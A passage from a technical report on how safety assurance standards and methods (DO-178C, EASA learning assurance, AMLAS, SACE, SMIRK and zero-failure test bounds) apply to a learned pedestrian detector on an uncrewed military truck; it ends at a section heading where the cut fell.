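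The −2 also cannot be traced to the requirement to stop for people, because it came from training and nobody worked it out from that requirement. A supplier could write a low-level requirement that reads "multiply *b* by −2", and a programmer could implement it perfectly, but it would have no parent requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements and requires the developer to pass them to the safety engineers for assessment. The engineers could assess the nine numbers in this example, but a real detector may have tens of millions.

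### What DO-178C can still show

After training, the detector is a fixed set of calculations, and DO-178C is well suited to showing that the truck's computer carries them out as designed. The developer can trace each operation to a description of the trained model and test that the program finishes in time, stays within its memory and handles extreme values. The standard also works as usual for the code that turns a detection into a braking command.

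This matters because developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one. In the example above, a crouching soldier who moves slowly might have *h* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.53, which gives a score of 0.03, and the truck brakes. If the truck's computer rounds its inputs to one decimal place, the score falls to 0 and the truck drives on, a failure that a developer who tested only the original model would not see.

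Verification under DO-178C can show that the software rounds as specified, but engineers must still determine how the rounding affects detection. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checking software and hardware items separately cannot establish how faithfully the implemented model matches the trained one, so engineers have to assess this after integration.

### Learning assurance

EASA keeps the existing controls on code and adds controls on data and training, which it calls learning assurance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it generalises and is robust enough.

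Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and the matching checks up the right. EASA's process is W-shaped because it goes down and up twice. Developers first set the requirements for the learned component, collect data, train the model and verify it. They then convert the model into the version that will run on board, verify that version and integrate it into the system. If results are poor, the team may go back to collect more data.

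**Data requirements serve many of the purposes that low-level requirements serve in ordinary software.** The applicant describes the operating domain as a set of parameters with ranges, including some that matter only to the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. For the truck, the supplier might state how dark it can get, how far away a person may be and how much mud may cover the lens. Some ranges depend on others. For example, the maximum detection distance may shrink in fog. Subject experts must then review whether the parameters are correct and complete. That review is the best chance of catching the missing sentries, but it depends on somebody thinking of posture and movement as parameters.

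The applicant must also set requirements for the data, covering its origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling, protection from corruption and how completely it represents the domain. EASA calls for separate training, validation and test sets. JSP 936, the British directive, calls EASA's validation set "test data" and its test set "verification data". If a contract mixed the two vocabularies, developers could end up tuning the model on the pictures meant for the final check.

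Generalisation means performing well on data that the model has not met before. Suppose *R* is the detector's true miss rate in its operating domain and *r* is the rate on the sample of pictures. A generalisation bound is a statement of the form

*R* ≤ *r* + *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

If *r* is 1 per cent, *ε* is 0.5 points and *δ* is 5 per cent, the supplier has 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most 1.5 per cent. The guarantee applies only if the pictures are a fair sample of what the truck will encounter. Theorists can also derive bounds from the training results and the complexity of the model, but for large networks the classical bounds on the miss rate are often so loose that they exceed 100 per cent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA still expects quantified bounds, usually from extensive testing combined with theory.

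The applicant must then show that the model withstands noise and small changes in its input, and that conversion has not degraded it. A supplier that later changes the onboard computer must analyse which parts of the assurance to repeat. The supplier need not qualify the training software unless it relies on that software as evidence that the model is sound. This concession is sensible because training tools change constantly and the supplier can examine the finished model directly.

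EASA warns that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives it sets, and that it does not yet have accepted methods for some of the hardest ones at the highest levels of criticality. It will therefore initially accept supervised learning only where the learned component contains no level A or B items, and unsupervised learning only at level D. An applicant also may not lower the level of individual items inside the learned component, for instance by splitting a detector into two networks and claiming that each is less critical.

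### How far EASA's rules have got

Issue 02 covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under a person's full oversight (Level 2). An uncrewed truck that brakes with nobody ready to override it would be Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August 2026.

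An anonymous blog summary of its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ideas that would interest a military buyer. The first uses the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability, so the supplier shows that an output arose within stated conditions instead of tracing it to a rule. The second lowers a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A supplier could make a strong case for this reduction for a truck that takes drivers off a road under fire.

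The rulemaking proposal came before Issue 03 and is narrower. EASA published it as NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal would bind a military supplier, because military aircraft fall outside EASA's remit and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

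### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

A concept paper sets out what a regulator expects of applicants, while an industry standard gives them an agreed process to follow. In 2019, EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International set up a joint committee to write such a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The draft treats the trained model and the data processing around it as a single unit, the machine learning constituent. Conventional standards still apply to the aircraft system that contains the constituent and to the code and hardware that implement it. The committee is adding only the objectives for the constituent itself, which cover requirements, data, training, verification and implementation and vary with the level of risk.

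*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the first issue as covering only supervised learning in models that do not adapt in service. The truck's detector would easily meet that condition. Developers cannot use the first issue if their hazard analysis gives a level above C. Information security and human factors are out of scope.

The standard has not been published yet. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to resolve, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the web page of EUROCAE's WG-114, the European half of the committee, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Reports with supporting information and worked cases are due in June 2027, so early users may have to interpret the objectives without them.

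According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished model. This objection is reasonable, since a team could follow every step carefully and still produce a network that confuses sentries with posts. But testing the finished model cannot replace control of the data, because a test set with no sentries would miss the same fault.

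### The American approach

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance keeps existing methods wherever they work and favours starting with low-risk uses. It also limits initial approvals to models that stay fixed after training.

In the project that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. They then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions on a single project.

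The precedent is real but limited. The function was level D, where DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tests against low-level requirements, so the break in the chain hardly mattered. The pilot could also ignore a bad recommendation. A conventional algorithm already existed, so engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any input they chose, but nobody has such an algorithm for recognising a soldier under a net.

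For each learned system, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model. These include its expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. For the truck, the supplier might have to show that a slight change in brightness never causes the model to miss a person it would otherwise detect.

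A separate line of American work would replace the long list of objectives with three "overarching properties". The FAA sponsored this work in the 2010s, before the agency had a policy on machine learning, and NASA researchers helped to develop it. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people want from the system. Correctness means that the implementation meets that definition in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation beyond what the definition requires does no unacceptable harm. Later work on airborne machine learning discusses these properties, for example *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024).

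None of the three properties mentions source code or low-level requirements, so a trained model could satisfy them in principle. Intent is no harder to show for the truck than for a conventional vehicle, at least at the level of "stop for anyone in the path". Correctness has to be shown largely through statistics. Innocuity is harder to show, because an engineer can remove an unneeded function from ordinary code but cannot identify the weights that the definition does not require. The supplier would have to argue from tests and from limits on what the detector can make the truck do. A British safety case needs much the same argument, so the properties give the supplier a good way to organise it but little new evidence.

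### What a military supplier could adopt today

DO-178C remains a good choice for the truck's braking software and for the code that runs the detector. There is no equivalent published civil aviation standard for training the detector. A supplier could read the ED-324 draft, but naming it in a contract would be risky while the committee may still change it.

EASA's Issue 02 is the most useful document available now. It is public, its objectives are specific enough for an evaluator to check, and many come with suggested ways to meet them. EASA states that it is not definitive guidance, so a supplier would struggle to present it as an established open standard. The better course is to adopt DO-178C for the code and write the relevant EASA objectives into the contract as additional safety requirements, which Def Stan 00-055 allows for. The supplier and the ministry would still need to agree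 on figures, since EASA does not specify, for example, how many images of dusk are enough.

The assurance level is a more serious obstacle than the paperwork. By analogy with aviation, a failure that kills one or two people would be classed as hazardous, which puts a detector with no backup at level B. EASA's initial policy and the first issue of ED-324 both go no higher than level C. Publishing ED-324 would therefore not help the supplier of such a truck unless a separate conventional device provided enough of the risk reduction to lower the detector's level.

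Even at level C, the supplier would have to address the differences between civil and military use, including an enemy's attempts to deceive the detector. A domain described by light, distance and weather would not include such attempts unless the military customer added them.

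## How a safety argument for a learned component is built

British defence standards let a supplier replace a broken trace with an alternative argument, but they do not describe one. EASA's learning assurance supplies many of the pieces, such as data requirements and robustness tests, but does not join them into a claim that a particular truck is safe. AMLAS, a method published by researchers at the University of York, does join them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a learned component into six stages, each of which ends in a written piece of argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version and applies it to a stop-sign detector as a worked example.

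Each stage has a pattern, an argument template with blanks for the system's details. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with boxes for claims, arguments and evidence. Engineers follow the stages as they develop the component and return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a fault.

| Stage | Input | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements and description of the truck and base | The detector meets its share of the truck's requirements | The arguments from the later stages |
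| 2. Requirements | The detector's share | The measurable requirements keep the original meaning | Expert review, simulation |
| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | The pictures are good enough to train and check the detector | Checks of the pictures and labels |
| 4. Training | Development pictures | The developers worked suitably and the model passes their own tests | Development log, internal test results |
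| 5. Verification | Finished model, unseen pictures | The model meets the requirements on data the developers never saw | Independent tests, some mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | Verified model, the truck's hardware | The truck still meets its requirements with the model installed | Integration tests, plans for monitoring |

### From "stop for people" to a measurable requirement

In the first stage, the supplier takes the hazard analysis of the whole truck and works out how much of each hazard depends on the detector. Suppose the truck meets someone in its path once every ten hours. The illustrative limit of 10⁻⁵ failures to stop per hour then allows one failure in 10,000 encounters. If the supplier reserves half of this allowance for the brakes, the computer and everything else, the detector may cause one failure in 20,000 encounters. This requirement would apply equally to a human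 lookout, since it does not yet mention pictures or neural networks.

This allocation can be wrong before anyone has trained a model. If a unit moves the truck to a depot where it meets two people an hour, a detector that only just meets its requirement will cause 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, ten times the limit for the whole truck. AMLAS does not cover the allocation. Its scoping pattern explicitly assumes that the wider safety process got it right, and the truck's safety case must justify that assumption. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a backup without machine learning can make the requirement on the learned component less strict. A human supervisor can too, although people tend to trust automation more than they should.

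In the second stage, engineers translate the detector's share into terms they can train and test against. Suppose the truck travels at 10 metres per second. It covers 5 metres while the software and brakes respond, needs 20 metres to stop when loaded on wet gravel, and should leave 5 metres of clearance. The detector must therefore have found the person by the time they are 30 metres away. If it can first make them out at 40 metres and the camera takes ten pictures a second, it has ten pictures to work with. With braking software that acts on three detections, the requirement might read:

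> When a person is in the truck's path, the detector shall report them in at least three of the ten pictures taken from 40 to 30 metres away, in all but 1 in 20,000 encounters. This applies by day and at dusk, in rain and light fog, to people standing, kneeling or lying down, in any clothing worn on the base.

The supplier would also need a limit on false alarms, since a truck that keeps stopping for bushes could strand its load in the open.

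This requirement counts encounters, not pictures, which matters because misses in the same encounter can share a cause. If the detector missed 10 per cent of pictures and each miss were independent, the chance of fewer than three detections in ten pictures would be about 1 in 2.7 million, far better than required. But a soldier under a camouflage net is under it in all ten pictures. If the detector misses one person in 1,000 in every picture, it fails in at least one encounter in 1,000, which is 20 times the allowance.

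Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in under 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean six false reports a minute, so later software would have to filter them. They then combine the three requirements into one target, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, a standard score that reflects missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The score is convenient for comparing models, but a detector that raises no false alarms and misses 8 per cent of signs can score 0.92 while failing the 95 per cent requirement. As Paterson and colleagues acknowledge, the supplier must therefore show separately that a model which reaches the target also meets all three requirements.

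### Data, training and verification

Because pictures stand in for a written specification, the supplier has to write requirements for them. Under AMLAS, the pictures must be relevant to the truck's camera and surroundings, complete enough to cover the stated conditions, accurately labelled, and balanced, with enough examples of each kind of thing the detector must recognise.

The number of pictures needed for completeness grows quickly. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, giving 1,728 combinations. Adding three postures and five kinds of clothing for the truck would bring the total to 25,920. Some combinations cannot occur, but the supplier would still have to photograph thousands, create them artificially or justify leaving them out. This stage can also fail when the pictures meet every written requirement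 but the requirements omit something, such as sentries who stand still.

Developers then train many candidate models, try them on internal test data, and log their design choices and reasons. Choosing the candidate with the best test result makes that result a biased estimate of its performance. If developers test 50 equally good models on the same data, the one with the fewest misses was probably the luckiest, and it will do worse on new pictures. Developers may also save time by starting from an existing model. For their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from a model used in an autonomous truck. A military supplier who started from a civilian pedestrian detector would need to check that the new model had not inherited the detector's weaknesses with camouflage.

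In the fifth stage, a separate team tests the chosen model on unseen pictures, as JSP 936 also requires. Paterson and colleagues want the team to gather these pictures with an "adversarial mindset", so the set should contain many difficult but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden person in fog and poor light, and does not have to be balanced. The team may also use formal verification, which can prove that the model's answer for a given picture will stay the same under any change smaller than a certain size. Formal verification does not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses, and a small change in pixel values may not correspond to anything that matters on a base.

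Verification is unreliable if the unseen pictures show the same soldiers on the same exercise as the training pictures, because the two sets are then too similar. The team may also have too few cases. To show a miss rate of at most one in 20,000 encounters with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 60,000 independent encounters without a miss.

Finally, engineers install the model on the truck's own computer and repeat the tests there, because rounding or a different software library may have changed its behaviour. They also record the assumptions behind the earlier results, including the truck's maximum speed. At 15 metres per second, the example truck needs 57.5 metres to respond, stop and leave its clearance, which is beyond the detector's range. A commander who raised the speed limit to that level would invalidate the safety argument even if the model stayed the same.

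The supplier must therefore plan to monitor both the detector and the assumptions. Such monitoring has already proved useful in medicine. Paterson and colleagues report that when hospitals began using a prostate cancer system assured with AMLAS, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified during design. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

### A complete case: SMIRK

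In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not develop it. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When radar finds an object that the car will reach within four seconds, a neural network decides from the camera picture whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects pictures unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

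The team chose an easy operating domain: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, always upright. Even so, the safety case required 34 items and was part of a two-year project. The team used three of the simulator's eight human figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification, so that the model could not pass by recognising a familiar figure. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification on 208,884 pictures.

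| Result on the verification pictures | Limit applied | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per picture, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone raised too many false alarms. The anomaly detector fixed this but increased the misses within 50 metres from 165 to about 2,900. Most of the extra misses involved a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification pictures. Across all distances, the misses for adult men rose from 54 to 2,600, while those for the adult woman rose only from 74 to 87. The likely explanation is that nobody dressed like him appeared in the development pictures, so the anomaly detector treated him as an anomaly.

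This may be acceptable for SMIRK because a driver is there to brake. An uncrewed truck with the same design would keep driving towards a person in an unfamiliar uniform. It should instead stop, or at least slow down, when its detector encounters something unfamiliar.

The results also confirm that misses come in clusters. If the pedestrian detector's misses had been independent, only about 0.002 per cent of five-picture sequences would have contained two or more. The observed figure was about 70 times higher. A supplier who calculated the risk per encounter from the miss rate per picture would greatly underestimate it.

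The safety case also gives two different limits for misses. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3 per cent. The complete system scored 2.3 per cent, so it meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. This may only be a drafting error, but it would matter in a real approval. Outsiders can find it because Borg and colleagues published the requirements, data and results together.

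Finally, the team tested the whole braking system. From 2,430 combinations of position, speed, direction and figure, it selected 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. SMIRK began emergency braking in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started no more than 20 metres ahead. Those two runs still met the requirement, which was to begin braking when a collision was imminent. The system also ignored every cone, cube and other simple shape in the tests. Such shapes are poor substitutes for the objects on a real road, which weakens this evidence. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of simulated negative examples among their main lessons.

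### Arguing about the whole vehicle

A truck with a good detector can still be unsafe, so York's companion method covers the rest of the system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It splits this into a claim about operation within a defined context and a claim about what happens outside it.

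Within the context, the supplier identifies the situations in which the truck could cause harm and writes a "safe operating concept" to control them. The concept might, for example, limit the truck to walking pace near tents. The supplier then breaks the concept down level by level, from the truck to its perception system and then to the detector. At each level, it must show that the design preserves the requirement and that any new ways of failing are controlled. AMLAS applies at the detector level, and the SACE argument above it justifies the assumption in AMLAS's first stage.

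The claim about operation outside the context matters especially in military use. The supplier must show that the truck detects when it is leaving its permitted conditions, makes the transition safely, and then follows a strategy that minimises risk. Stopping is probably the best strategy in thick fog on a base, but a truck that stops on a road under fire may block the vehicles behind it. The supplier therefore cannot choose the strategy without knowing how commanders will use the truck.

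SACE has eight stages, all of which precede deployment. It covers single autonomous systems but not the additional risks of several working together, so it would not be enough for a convoy of uncrewed trucks. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend complementary guidance, including SCSC-153B, a set of assurance objectives from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body.

### Monitors, change and defeaters

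Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote safety argument templates for Dstl. One use they assume is an autonomous vehicle, very similar to the example truck, that carries equipment over roads and grass but not through marsh or minefields. They define "acceptably safe" by reference to British defence policy, including Def Stan 00-056, so their templates fit a British military safety case more directly than York's do.

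Their template for safety monitors has three guards, one each for the environment, the health of the equipment and the vehicle's behaviour. On the truck, these might check that there is enough light, that the camera is working and that the speed is within limits. The supplier must also justify the combination, because three sound guards can still leave a hazard uncovered.

Another template deals with change. One branch of the overall argument covers whether the truck meets its requirements when it enters service, and another covers whether it will continue to meet them. In the second branch, the supplier argues that each agreed change is adequate, that engineers implement and deploy it correctly, and that the tools and procedures for making changes are sound. A supplier who expects to retrain the detector can therefore begin this branch before the first delivery.

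The most distinctive addition is the defeater, a stated reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. If the claim is that the detector fails in no more than one encounter in 20,000, a rebutting defeater would be the truck failing to detect three kneeling soldiers during a short trial, which gives a reason to believe the claim is false. An undercutting defeater would be the supplier learning that the people who labelled the pictures overlooked soldiers lying down. The detector might still be as good as claimed, but the test would no longer be good evidence for the claim.

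The supplier writes each defeater into the argument and answers it with new evidence, a narrower claim or an explanation of why it does not apply. Looking for defeaters goes further than collecting counter-evidence, because a reviewer can state a defeater before anyone has observed a failure. Adelard held two workshops where staff from the ministry and Dstl and experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters. Outsiders are useful because people who have built a case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

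Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for backing evidence that each test report is trustworthy. They admit this can become recursive, since the backing evidence must also be trustworthy. At some point the accountable person has to accept something without further proof.

### Defence use so far

Little has been published about military use of AMLAS. Dstl's 2021 guide drew on AMLAS, according to Paterson and colleagues, but none of the three worked examples on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page is military. The examples are a satellite that detects wildfires, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and SMIRK.

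The clearest defence example comes from Thales UK. In the conference talk *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026), a product safety engineer at the company, described aligning the assurance of naval electro-optic systems with AMLAS. Electro-optic sensors include cameras and thermal imagers. The framework requires more assurance as human control decreases, from a person who approves each action to one who only supervises. It also includes health monitoring, watchdogs (simple devices that react when a computer stops responding) and the ability to keep working after a fault.

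Thales combines two methods for finding hazards. STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) examines how the control of a system could become unsafe. SOTIF, from the car industry, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for their surroundings. The summary of the talk describes this structure but gives no error rates. The summary is evidence that a defence company finds AMLAS useful for organising its work, but not that a naval safety case built this way has persuaded an accountable person.

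### How much evidence is enough

AMLAS shows a supplier where each piece of evidence belongs but not how much is needed. The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. For instance, SMIRK's requirement to identify 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres reuses a figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that the figure worked for their system, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries.

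AMLAS can fairly leave such figures open because it is a general method. A miss rate that is acceptable for a slow truck on a fenced route would be reckless in a crowd, so the threshold has to come from the risk that someone is willing to accept. The truck's limit of one failure in 20,000 encounters was calculated this way, but the calculation gives only the rate that the supplier must claim. It does not establish how confident the accountable person should be that the claim is true. Def Stan 00-055 requires confidence in proportion to risk without defining it for learned components, and SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so a supplier can follow all three documents and still have no threshold.

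Some researchers try to calculate confidence instead. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating it while the system is in use. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common version, ten trials without a failure give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while 1,000 give 0.998 and 0.002. The method therefore distinguishes a claim that has failed its tests from one that has had little testing, a difference that a single probability can hide.

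Putting a number on evidence such as "experts reviewed the labels" is harder, as is combining numbers across a large argument. Suppose a case rests on 30 claims and the supplier has 99 per cent confidence in each. If the supplier treats the claims as independent and multiplies, confidence in the whole is 74 per cent. If another author splits each claim in two and assigns 99 per cent to each part, the result falls to 55 per cent, although the truck and the tests are the same. Graydon and Holloway reviewed such techniques in 2017 and found that they can give implausible results. Researchers are still studying the basic questions. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) concerns how to combine confidence across an argument, and *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) concerns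 whether the methods scale to larger cases.

Defeaters offer a less numerical answer, in which the supplier keeps working until reviewers judge that no significant doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this qualitative approach to be the practical one in many situations and describe the calculation of confidence as "very much a research topic". The weakness of the qualitative approach is that reviewers may list few doubts either because the case is strong or because they lacked imagination.

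For the truck, the supplier should use statistics where it can count encounters and use defeaters for everything else. Before testing, it should agree with the accountable person on what would count as a pass. A single confidence score for the whole case would add little, since the accountable person would still need to know which doubts it reflects.

### Reinforcement learning and generative models

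The York researchers designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for models that learn by trial and error. Such a model generates its own training data as it acts, so there is no fixed data set to inspect, and the third stage instead produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. Engineers must also examine whole sequences of actions, because a series of individually reasonable moves may end in a collision.

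The method's test case was a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent, and spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Result | Developers' test, 1,000 runs | General verification, 500 runs | Starts near the obstacle, 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
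| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.94 steps | 15.51 steps | 23.48 steps |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the verification team started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should return to the third stage, which is how the method should work. But the first pass was already doubtful. With 1,000 runs, a result of 60.2 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. An average of 16 steps in unsafe zones also does not show that every mission stayed within 20. AMLAS gave the engineers a structure for presenting these results, but it did not prevent them from accepting weak ones.

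The researchers have so far applied this extension only in simulation, and they plan to repeat the task with a physical robot. The sepsis system also uses reinforcement learning, but it advises on doses rather than controlling a machine.

The method does not cover generative models, which produce text or other content. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. York has since published a broader approach called the BIG argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes it as covering the technical and social sides of AI safety for whole systems. A supplier who wanted a language model to turn a commander's typed orders into routes for the truck would still need evidence about the model itself. The AMLAS stages for data and verification would be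 hard to apply, because the supplier may not know what the model was trained on and one order can have many acceptable answers. It would be easier to argue that a conventional program checks every route against fixed limits before the truck moves.

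## How much testing can prove about failure rates

AMLAS requires tests on data that the developers have never seen, but it doesn't specify how many. When a safety case claims a failure rate, probability theory sets the minimum number of tests needed to support the claim. That minimum is lowest when the system never fails during the trial.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the truck meets *n* people in a trial and stops for all of them. If it fails in each encounter with probability *p*, and the encounters are independent, the probability of this clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers conventionally rule out any *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest *p* that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

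*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 100 clean encounters, the exact bound is 2.95 per cent and the approximation gives 3 per cent. Supporting the truck's limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 clean encounters.

Engineers often need a failure rate per hour rather than per input. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows how to convert between them. If software receives *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability *p*, it survives *T* hours with probability (1 − *p*)^(*KT*), which is very close to e^(−*KpT*). Writing *λ* for the hourly failure rate *Kp* and setting the survival probability to 0.05 gives *λ* ≈ 3/*T*. The University of York applies the same factor of three to cars. To argue for 3.85 million km between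 collisions, a manufacturer must drive 11.6 million km without one.

The 95 per cent figure means that a truck worse than the bound had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that this truck is better than the bound may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

The bound assumes that the truck and its software stay the same, that outcomes are independent, that the trial has the same mix of conditions as service, and that testers notice every failure. One failure raises the 3 to 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3.

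### The truck's test hours

To show that the truck fails to stop at most once per 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), the supplier needs about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. Twenty trucks that each run eight hours a day accumulate 58,400 hours a year, so the trial takes about five years. If the supplier retrains the detector halfway through, the count may have to start again.

In 90 days, the same trucks log 14,400 hours. Even if they never fail to stop in that time, the trial supports an upper bound of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is 20 times too high. If each truck then works 2,000 hours a year, the trial cannot rule out about eight failures to stop a year across the fleet.

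The long trial is also hard for a supplier to pass. A truck that exactly meets the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate must be about one twenty-eighth of the limit.

The short trial is still worth running because it exposes trucks that fail often. A truck that fails 10⁻³ times per hour is almost certain to fail at least once in 14,400 hours. But one that fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, ten times the limit, has a 24 per cent chance of finishing the trial without a failure.

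Testers can save time by staging encounters. The truck meets someone in its path only once every ten hours, so most of the trial doesn't test whether it stops. With a dummy on the track every two minutes, 20 trucks would complete 30,000 encounters in about a week. Butler and Finelli calculated the same effect for a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second in use to 16 days for one that receives one input a month.

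The arithmetic is sound for staged encounters, but these are a different sample from encounters in actual use. If testers use 40 dummies on six tracks, the result supports a claim about those dummies and tracks. It applies to soldiers on a base only if the mix of posture, clothing, light and movement is the same, and it doesn't cover anything the testers did not think to stage.

### The limits found in 1993

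Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean run implies about the future. For an observer with no prior beliefs about the software, they calculated that after *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run without failure therefore has a one-half chance of running for as long again without failure. After a failure-free 90-day trial, the truck fleet would have a 50 per cent chance of completing another 14,400 hours without a failure, and about a 13 per cent chance of completing 100,000. An observer who wants a median of 10⁹ hours to the next failure must first observe 10⁹ failure-free hours. One who wants a median of 10⁶ hours but will test for only 1,000 must more or less believe, before testing starts, that the median is 10⁶ hours.

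Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because further gains in reliability take more and more testing. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. As its developers removed faults, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. The developers needed nearly 12 times the testing for less than four times the reliability, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the remaining faults cause failures only rarely.

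Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers writing in the same year, reached a similar conclusion for flight software. Even if they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure of a system that meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement. They call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ moderate reliability.

The truck's limit falls in the moderate range, so testing could in principle show that the truck meets it. A manufacturer with 2,000 identical trucks could log 300,000 hours in 19 days, but the military supplier has only 20 trucks.

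### Counting what is known before the trial

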